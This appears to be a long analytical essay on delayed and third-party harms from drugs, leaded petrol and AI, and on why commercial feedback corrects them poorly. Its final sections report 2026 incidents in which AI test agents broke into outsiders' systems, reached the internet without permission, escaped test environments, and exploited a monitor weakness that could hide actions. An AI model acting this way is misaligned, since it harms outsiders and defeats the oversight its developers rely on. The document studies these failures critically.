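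The number of people a slow fault reaches before anyone can correct it depends on how fast the product spreads:

exposure before correction = rate of use × latency

If 10 million people a month start using a chatbot and the harm takes 18 months to appear, the fault will have reached 180 million people before the first signal, assuming that successor models share it. If only the first model has the fault, replacing it in month 6 limits exposure to 60 million people, and the discovery in month 18 comes too late to protect any of them. Fast replacement therefore removes faults peculiar to one model without anyone having to discover them, but not faults that come from a shared training method or from the way people use chatbots in general.

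Growth in use makes the early evidence look better than it should. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, use doubles with each model, and harm takes 18 months to appear. If the first model accounts for one unit of use, the next three account for two, four and eight. After two years there have been 15 units of use, but only the harm from the first unit has appeared. The developer has seen a fifteenth of the harm that this use will cause, and the rest will keep appearing for another 18 months even if the developer fixes the fault that day.

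### Why a distant loss is a weak incentive

A company that expects to earn 10% a year on its investments would value a $100 million loss in 20 years at about $15 million today. A precaution costing $20 million would look like a bad investment, even though it would prevent a loss five times as large. The same loss in 18 months would be valued at about $87 million, so discounting gives the company little reason to neglect harms that appear that quickly.

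Staff turnover can weaken commercial feedback even before the product changes. The managers who approved a release may have collected their bonuses and left before it causes harm, and their successors have little to gain from looking for old mistakes.

The law also limits how long a manufacturer is liable for a defective product. Under the European Union's older rules, liability generally ended ten years after the product went on sale. New rules, which cover software and apply to products sold from December 2026, extend this to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A longer limit helps only if the company still exists, and many asbestos producers went bankrupt while people were still falling ill.

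In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a broader difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this, and he wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies they could correct cheaply if their choice turned out to be wrong.

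The model is often the easiest part of an AI deployment to change. OpenAI restored an older version of ChatGPT within a day when the new one proved too flattering. But when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users had grown so attached to the model that their protests persuaded the company to bring it back, and it stayed available for another six months. Companies also rebuild their working methods around AI, and employees may stop practising what it does for them. A developer cannot undo these attachments, working methods or lost skills by rolling back the model.

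### DES: a rare cancer twenty years later

American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, to pregnant women between 1940 and 1971, mainly to prevent miscarriages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, approved the drug for sale, and *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter…* describes it as the first to pass the agency's new rules.

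Researchers showed in 1953 that the drug did not work, using one of the first randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment or a comparison. But two Harvard physicians had proposed that a lack of oestrogen caused failed pregnancies, and their theory was so popular that doctors overlooked the trial. Their patients' experience did not correct them either, because a woman who took DES and had a healthy baby had reason to be grateful for the drug, although she would probably have had a healthy baby anyway. According to *Revisiting Estrogen for the Treatment of Endocrine-Resistant Breast Cancer*, about 25,000 pregnant women a year still received DES in the 1960s.

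Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston were the first to notice the harm. Until 1966, the hospital had never recorded a case of vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. Over the next three years, the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst saw several cases in young women. Their mothers told him they had taken DES while pregnant.

Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer tested the connection in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971). They used a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have an illness with those of similar people who don't. They matched each of eight patients with four healthy women born in the same hospital within five days of her, then asked the mothers of all 40 women about medicines, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant with their daughters, and none of the other 32 mothers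 had.

Eight patients were enough because the pattern was so extreme. If one mother in twenty had taken DES, the chance of finding at least seven among eight by coincidence would have been about 1 in 170 million. The patients' mothers had also had more bleeding and miscarriages than the others, which might have suggested a different cause, but doctors prescribed DES for those same problems. Herbst and his colleagues asked for more research and advised doctors to stop giving the drug to pregnant women. The FDA issued the same advice later that year, though European doctors continued to prescribe DES until 1978.

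By then, between 5 and 10 million American mothers and children had been exposed, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*. About 1 in 1,000 of the daughters developed the cancer, roughly 40 times the usual risk. Prescriptions in the 1960s alone, after a trial had found the drug useless, would account for about 250,000 pregnancies, 125,000 daughters and 125 cancers.

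Infertility and premature birth were more common harms than the cancer. By age 45, 33% of women exposed before birth had experienced infertility, compared with 15% of other women, and 53% had given birth prematurely, compared with 18%. Yet doctors discovered the cancer first, because almost nothing else caused it in young women. Infertility has many causes, so a doctor with an infertile patient had no particular reason to suspect a pill her mother had taken 30 years earlier. People can trace a rare but distinctive harm sooner than a common one with many possible causes.

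Tracing exposure became harder as the records aged. According to the CDC, doctors across the United States searched their files after 1971 to find and warn women who had taken DES. Many exposed people still cannot confirm their exposure because the doctor has died or the clinic has thrown the files away. Companies had sold the drug under dozens of names, so daughters who knew they had been exposed often could not tell which company had made the drug. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed such women to sue the main manufacturers, with each liable in proportion to its market share. Until New York changed its law in 1986, the time limit for suing there began at exposure, so women could lose the right to sue before they had any symptoms.

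Researchers were still measuring the cancer risk half a century later. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence of one peak in cases at age 20 and a smaller one at 42. In cancer registries covering 91% of Americans, White and colleagues found 186 cases at ages 45 to 49 among women born when doctors prescribed DES. They would have expected about 58. They could not tell which of these women had been exposed, so they relied on year of birth. With so few cases, the true increase could have been anything from 9% to almost sixteenfold.

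### Vioxx: a common illness with a hidden cause

The harm from Vioxx occurred sooner and was easy to notice, but it was hard to trace to the drug. The American company Merck sold this painkiller (rofecoxib) from May 1999 to September 2004. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). It increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many users were older people with arthritis, who often have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one could not tell whether Vioxx was responsible.

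The first strong warning about Vioxx came from a trial that Merck ran to show the drug was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial compared the two drugs in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach and bowel problems, but about 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

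No one in the trial took a placebo, an inactive pill, so the difference could mean either that Vioxx was causing heart attacks or that naproxen was preventing them. Merck's researchers favoured the second explanation. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does, but this was hard to rule out without a placebo group. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia and colleagues, 2018) reports that the FDA received the results in June 2000 and that a warning about heart attacks and strokes appeared on the label in April 2002. If Vioxx gained its 80 million users at a steady rate, about 27 million of them started taking it in those 22 months.

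A second Merck trial settled the question, though it too was designed for another purpose. It tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, and this time Merck compared the drug with a placebo. After 18 months of treatment, patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

The number of people Vioxx harmed is uncertain. The second trial found 16 additional heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients without a history of heart disease. Moslemzadeh and colleagues note that this rate could mean 1.3 million additional cases among 80 million users worldwide. That is probably too high, because many people took Vioxx only briefly, and the same researchers found a clear increase in risk only after three months of continuous use. In 2005, David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused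 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Merck had also made the harm harder to see. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, the published report of another Merck trial left out some participants' deaths. The report's lead author said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft. When harm is delayed, a company can use the time to correct its product, or to defend it if it is selling well.

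### What drug trials and surveillance can detect

Trials before sale are good at finding common harms that appear quickly but poor at finding rare ones. A harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing even once among 3,000 patients. Trials cannot find harms that take longer to develop than the trial lasts, and they can miss harms to people they leave out. The early Vioxx trials gave the drug to few patients with heart disease, but *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that 69% of older arthritis patients in Western Australia were also taking medicines for heart or circulatory disease.

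Even if the 1953 trial of DES had followed every family for 20 years, it would probably have missed the cancer the drug can cause in daughters. About 840 women in the trial received DES. Roughly 420 of their children would have been girls, and at a rate of 1 case per 1,000 girls, there was only about a one-in-three chance that any of them would develop the cancer.

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. This works best when the illness is unusual and follows soon after the drug. It works badly for heart attacks, which people rarely think to report as side effects because they seem to need no explanation. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious side effects go unreported.

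One study examined whether ordinary medical records could have revealed the cardiovascular risks of Vioxx sooner. It used British family doctors' records to compare 3,218 Vioxx users who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Current use was associated with an 18% higher risk than past use, and the association would have become statistically clear three years after the drug's launch.

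A second method, the case-crossover study, found the problem after two years. It compares patients with themselves at earlier times, so lifelong differences between people cannot distort the result. Patients had been taking Vioxx in 42% of the three-month periods just before their heart attacks, compared with 29% of earlier periods. If the drug were harmless, the first figure should have been no higher than the second.

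This method can overstate the risk of new products, because when a drug's popularity is growing, people are more likely to be taking it in a recent period than in an earlier one, whether or not it harms them. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which may partly explain why they estimated almost a fourfold risk after two years but less than double over the whole period. They also cite a Danish study that used a related method and found the danger would have been visible after 18 months, so the general conclusion seems sound.

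All these researchers knew which drug and which illness to examine. A regulator searching for unknown harms has to check thousands of combinations of drug and illness, and at the usual statistical threshold, 1,000 harmless combinations will produce about 25 false warnings. With better records, the harm from Vioxx would have been traced sooner, but somebody would still have had to pick it out from a long list of possible harms.

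### Endoscopists who work with AI

The best-known evidence of a slow harm from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible adenomas (growths that may turn into cancer) on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports a randomised trial in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not.

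In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and their colleagues in Poland studied how doctors who had become used to AI performed without it. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists had performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him, and suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the explanation.

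A fall of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers observed ordinary clinics and did not assign some doctors to work without the software throughout. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the result. Workload is an obvious possibility, since the clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, and hurried doctors may miss more. Sánchez considers the finding an early signal that needs confirmation.

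A Norwegian follow-up has not confirmed it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
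|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between. A moderate loss of skill is still possible, but a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely.

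The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers examined their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might fade once the AI is gone. But ordinary learning could have hidden some loss in their study, since the less experienced doctors had been in it for 24 months on average by the final phase. A few of these doctors also performed very few colonoscopies in that phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better, though they studied only six doctors.

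If the Polish finding is right, patients will be slow to notice the harm. Most adenomas never become cancer, and those that do usually take around ten years. A patient whose doctor missed one in 2022 might fall ill in the 2030s, after the hospital had replaced the software several times, and would have no reason to connect the illness with the software. Researchers could look for the problem much sooner only because clinics already record how often each doctor finds a growth. Few other professions measure their members' unassisted skill so regularly.

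### Dependence on chatbots

Chatbot users might also become emotionally dependent in ways that show only after months or years. In a trial published in March 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

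But the participants chose how long to talk, so this result does not show that longer conversations caused the loneliness. Lonely people may have talked more. The factors the researchers controlled, such as whether people used voice or text, had smaller and less consistent effects. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not establish whether using one at all makes people lonelier. Merck's comparison of Vioxx with naproxen had the same weakness because it had no placebo group.

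In December 2025, Hannah Kirk and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported larger randomised trials with 3,532 participants. They altered a model's internal activity to make it show more or less relationship-seeking behaviour towards the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of heavy use did not measurably improve their mental or social health.

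This is better evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved. It is also evidence against relying on commercial feedback, because a company that counts returning users would see growing attachment as a success, even if the users enjoyed the conversations less. But four weeks is a short time to study a relationship, and neither trial shows whether the attachment fades, as the endoscopists' loss of skill may do, or deepens over several years.

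### Flaws in AI-written code

AI-written code can do its job and still have a security flaw. Customers test whether the program works, so the flaw may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 tasks in which security mattered. It produced 1,689 programs, about 40% of which had security flaws. The researchers chose tasks where mistakes were likely, so the 40% figure is not an estimate for ordinary code.

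Trials have given mixed results on whether AI assistants lead programmers to write less secure code. Neil Perry and colleagues gave security-related tasks to 47 people, some of whom could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks and were more likely to believe it was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues set 58 students a different programming task and found that the AI's help increased serious security flaws by no more than about 10%. The assistant in Perry's study ran on Codex, a model OpenAI had withdrawn from general use by the time the study appeared at a conference in November 2023. Anyone choosing an assistant by then had to guess how far the results applied to newer models.

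Newer models have not necessarily solved the problem. In 2025, Veracode gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models and found security flaws in 45% of the results. Newer models were better at writing code that worked, but their code was no more secure. Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits when customers worry about such flaws, but the finding is plausible because users complain far more readily about crashes than about weaknesses they cannot see.

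Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues found in 2022 that security flaws in large open-source projects had survived for more than four years on average. One flaw in Log4j, a small program used inside a great deal of other software, dated from 2013, and nobody reported it until late 2021. Withdrawing a model does not repair the code it has written, so flaws in that code can remain for years afterward. AI tools that search code may find such flaws sooner, although attackers can use these tools too.

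### What logs can and cannot trace

Optimists can reply that AI companies have much better records than doctors had in 1971. A chatbot's logs can record which model a person used, when they used it and the full conversation, so investigators would not have to ask a mother which drugs she took 20 years earlier. If someone suspected a new harm, the developer could search millions of old conversations in days and compare users before and after a change of model. OpenAI has used old conversations in a similar way to measure how often its models misbehaved.

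This reply is strong when the harm is visible in the conversation. If anyone had searched the flattering chatbot's conversations for signs of distress, they could have traced its effects much faster. But most slow harms appear elsewhere. A chatbot's logs do not record a divorce, a failed exam or a lost skill, and an endoscopy program's logs do not record a cancer ten years later. Moslemzadeh and colleagues could trace the harm from Vioxx because the same medical files recorded both prescriptions and heart attacks. Nobody has comparable files linking people's use of AI to what happens to them afterwards.

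Such files would carry their own risks, because they would combine people's most private conversations with their medical histories. But privacy rules can also make delayed harm harder to trace. White and colleagues note that doctors reported fewer cases to a specialist registry of DES-related cancers after an American medical privacy law took effect in 2003, just as many of the daughters were reaching middle age. Many business customers require AI developers to delete their data quickly, and people who run a model on their own computers may keep no logs.

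Investigators also need a comparison group of people who were not exposed. Herbst's study worked because most mothers had never taken DES. When almost everyone in a profession or a school uses AI, researchers may struggle to find similar people who don't. If people use several chatbots, it is even harder to tell which one was responsible. It would help if developers released a new feature in some regions a few months before others and compared the regions later, but they would have to plan the comparison before they knew what harm to look for.

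Finally, investigators may need the old model. Logs show what it wrote, but investigators have to run it again under different conditions to find out why. METR could not do this after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved. Storing a model costs little compared with training it, and in November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

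## Harm to people who are not customers

A company with good records can tell whom its product has harmed, but it also needs a reason to act on that information. It may lose the business of customers it harms, but third parties have no business to withdraw. Economists call harm to third parties an externality, because it falls outside the transaction and neither the buyer nor the seller has to pay for it.

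Suppose an AI shopping agent saves its user $5 on a purchase by loading pages from 500 small websites so often that it costs each owner 2 cents. The owners together lose $10, twice what the user saves, but the user will still recommend the agent. A million such purchases would cost website owners $10 million, or $20 each if the cost were spread equally over 500,000 owners. Few of them would trace a slightly higher bill to the agent, and nobody would hire a lawyer over $20. Commercial feedback can therefore fail because the owners don't notice the harm or can't trace it, even before anyone asks who should pay for it.

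Victims can sometimes bargain with the company instead. *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), by the economist Ronald Coase, discusses a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. If the quiet was worth more to the doctor than the machinery was to the confectioner, the doctor could pay the confectioner to stop. If the law was on the doctor's side, the confectioner could offer to pay the doctor to accept the noise. Such a deal is feasible between two neighbours but not for half a million website owners, each of whom would prefer that someone else negotiate.

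### Whether customers mind

Customers sometimes object to harm to others. In April 1990, after a boycott, the three largest American tuna brands announced they would stop buying tuna caught by methods that killed dolphins. Shoppers had seen film of dolphins dying in the nets, and they could easily eat something else. When buyers know about a harm and can easily avoid contributing to it, commercial feedback can protect outsiders too.

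More often customers are indifferent, if only because they never find out about the harm. The shopping agent's user does not see the websites' bills and would not get a better product if the developer reduced those bills. A fix would cost the developer money without increasing its sales.

Some customers benefit when an AI system harms someone else. The National Law Review reports that in the summer of 2026 an AI system cancelled a stranger's reservation to help its user jump a waiting list. The user may have been appalled, or pleased to get the table. A developer that judged its agents by whether users got what they asked for would have recorded a success, much as OpenAI did when test users returned more often to its flattering chatbot. Stronger competition for customers makes this kind of harm more likely.

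In an opinion piece on AI companies' plans to sell shares to the public, Khomyn applies the same reasoning to disasters. She calls AI safety a public good because each company profits from moving fast but bears only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophic failure. She concludes that without government standards, spending on safety will lose companies money. This conclusion is too broad, because some safety work also makes a product more reliable, and customers will pay for reliability. Her argument is much stronger for precautions that protect only people who are not customers.

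### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a useful comparison because the same additive poisoned two groups who were not customers: factory workers and the general public. Companies protected the workers within about two years, but the public had to wait half a century.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when some of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Drivers got smoother and more powerful cars. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive.

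In October 1924, five men who made the additive at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, died of lead poisoning. Dozens of others fell ill, some with hallucinations. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, New York City banned the fuel, and the public learned that workers had also died at plants in Ohio and elsewhere in New Jersey. Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925 while the U.S. Surgeon General investigated the danger. By the time sales resumed in 1926, manufacturers had adopted stricter procedures for making and handling the additive and had begun to monitor workers' health.

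The workers were not customers, so they could not withhold purchases, but their employers could hardly overlook the illnesses because the men fell ill quickly, in the same building and with alarming symptoms. Customers had not applied pressure, but newspapers and city governments then did.

The poisoning of the public was much harder to see. Cars released the lead in their exhaust, and it built up in people's bodies over years. A child who did slightly worse at school because of it had no symptom a doctor would recognise. At a conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the damage would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General examined 252 people, including drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned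 that the fuel had not been in use long enough to rule out slower harm, and asked for the research to continue.

For the next four decades, most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory depended on the industry's money. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm below a certain level. He cited the lead he had found in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic. Critics later noted that the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so they were a poor comparison group.

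Drivers had little reason to complain about leaded petrol, because a driver who gave it up would have lost some engine performance and still breathed the lead from other cars.

The evidence against leaded gasoline eventually came from scientists who did not depend on selling it. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, kept finding stray lead in his samples while measuring the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues compared Massachusetts children with high and low levels of lead in their milk teeth. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests, even after the researchers allowed for family differences.

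The first large cuts in leaded petrol came from rules on other exhaust pollutants. To meet the limits in a 1970 American law, carmakers began fitting catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so most new cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also restricted lead on health grounds and had to defend its rules in court against Ethyl. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, in step with the amount in petrol.

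Even then, many customers chose leaded petrol, which was cheaper. By the early 1980s, more than one in ten drivers whose cars needed unleaded were using leaded. Partly to stop them, the EPA cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by about 90% between mid-1985 and the start of 1986. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country where ordinary filling stations sold it, stopped in July 2021.

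In 2022, Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood lead exposure, much of it from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. The United Nations Environment Programme credits the worldwide phase-out of leaded petrol with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Both figures come from models and could be badly wrong, but even a small fraction of either would far exceed the harm in the factories.

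The harm was also slow and hard to trace, so the delay cannot be blamed entirely on the fact that the victims were not customers. People who are not customers can get a quick response when their injuries are sudden and conspicuous, like those of the men at Bayway.

### AI agents that broke into other people's systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into outsiders' computer systems. In each case, the developer had given the agent a task, and the victim had no part in that task.

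| Victim | Intrusion | Developer knew | Victim knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July |
| Three organisations that Anthropic has not named | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July, at least for two of them |
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. By then, OpenAI's agents had been able to run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and had downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

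OpenAI was Hugging Face's customer in this case, so Hugging Face could not punish OpenAI by taking its business elsewhere. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI got in touch the next day to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents a day later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

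OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the agents, but the staff on duty let the test continue, Axios reports. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The May and June warnings were weaker evidence than a break-in, but OpenAI still changed course only after an outsider had been harmed and had said so publicly.

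OpenAI then withdrew the main model involved, isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a serious breach, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should stop the activity if they cannot.

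Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during testing, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Within a day it had found the three intrusions among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. In the worst, a model obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July and was still trying to contact the third when it published its account three days later.

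Anthropic had told its models that they were working in a simulation, and at first it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In a later review, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour and a monitor that can block an action, end the task and alert a person. It also asked the outside organisations that test its models without the usual cyber safeguards to check that their test environments are isolated before each test, tell the model what is off limits and watch it in real time.

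OpenAI took much longer to report a breach in Australia after learning of it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company had documented the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, as part of a review of billions of agent runs. It told no one in Australia for another 29 days, then emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

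Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney in October to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had learned it was better to warn them even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email. OpenAI now promises to notify victims immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

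Unlike Hugging Face, a technology company with a capable security team, Services Australia and the two organisations Anthropic reached had no warning of their own. They depended on the developer to search its records, recognise the harm and admit it, even though the admission would embarrass the company. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but nobody has published how many already knew.

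### The pauses that followed

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then gradually resumed this work. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company said these measures had caused great cost and delay to its research.

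OpenAI also attributed its August pause to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of exceptionally dangerous cyberattacks, so the pause cannot be treated purely as a response to the harm Hugging Face had suffered. But it did follow damage to somebody outside the company, unlike OpenAI's earlier pause over a long-running model.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also mentions that around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says that effort began in early April, more than three months before it discovered the break-ins, so by that account it was not a response to them.

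Anthropic's April effort was meant to protect its models, its customers' data and its internal systems. The company had realised that attackers might want to steal its models and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its security. By the company's own account, this work missed the testing of models, especially by outside partners, and models later harmed strangers during that testing. One case cannot establish a pattern, but this one is consistent with the theory of externalities, because the company first addressed the dangers to itself and its customers.

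In another incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. On 25 September, it disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites during the summer. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. In another, they found access keys at the Department of Education but collected only public data.

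The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes the pause as coming hours after this disclosure. But according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause would therefore have started on 20 September, before the public knew that agents had probed government websites. If OpenAI's count is right, the pause was a response to the company's own monitoring more than to that week's headlines.

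Before resuming frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its test systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including some that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. Outside evaluators have not confirmed that its defences now work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

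### Why the developers responded

There is no sign that customers left OpenAI over these incidents. In mid-August, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put the company's revenue at more than $40 billion a year. On 29 September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* put it close to $70 billion. At face value, revenue rose by up to 75% in less than seven weeks, while the company was explaining a series of incidents.

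The higher figure comes from unnamed sources, and the two reports may not have measured revenue in the same way. The growth also doesn't show what customers would have done without the incidents. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, and a stronger model can attract new business while the incidents drive some away. Even if the figures are roughly right, they can rule out only a collapse like the one Tylenol suffered.

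The incidents still give optimists some evidence. Two competing companies interrupted valuable work after their products harmed people who were not paying them. Both published embarrassing details, and Anthropic searched for victims who had not complained. According to Information Age, OpenAI said that reviewing its old records was costing more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, it would spend over $180 million in a year to find harm that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

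A sceptic would argue that disclosure, outside inquiry and politics put pressure on the companies to respond, and that lost sales played no visible part. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI discovered its own part in it. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed its part. The Australian breach turned up in a review that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack, and the company apologised at a parliamentary hearing. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

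The sceptic's explanation of the timing seems better, though the companies had selfish reasons to act too. In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, so better isolation protects OpenAI as well as outsiders. Both companies had investors to reassure before their expected stock market listings.

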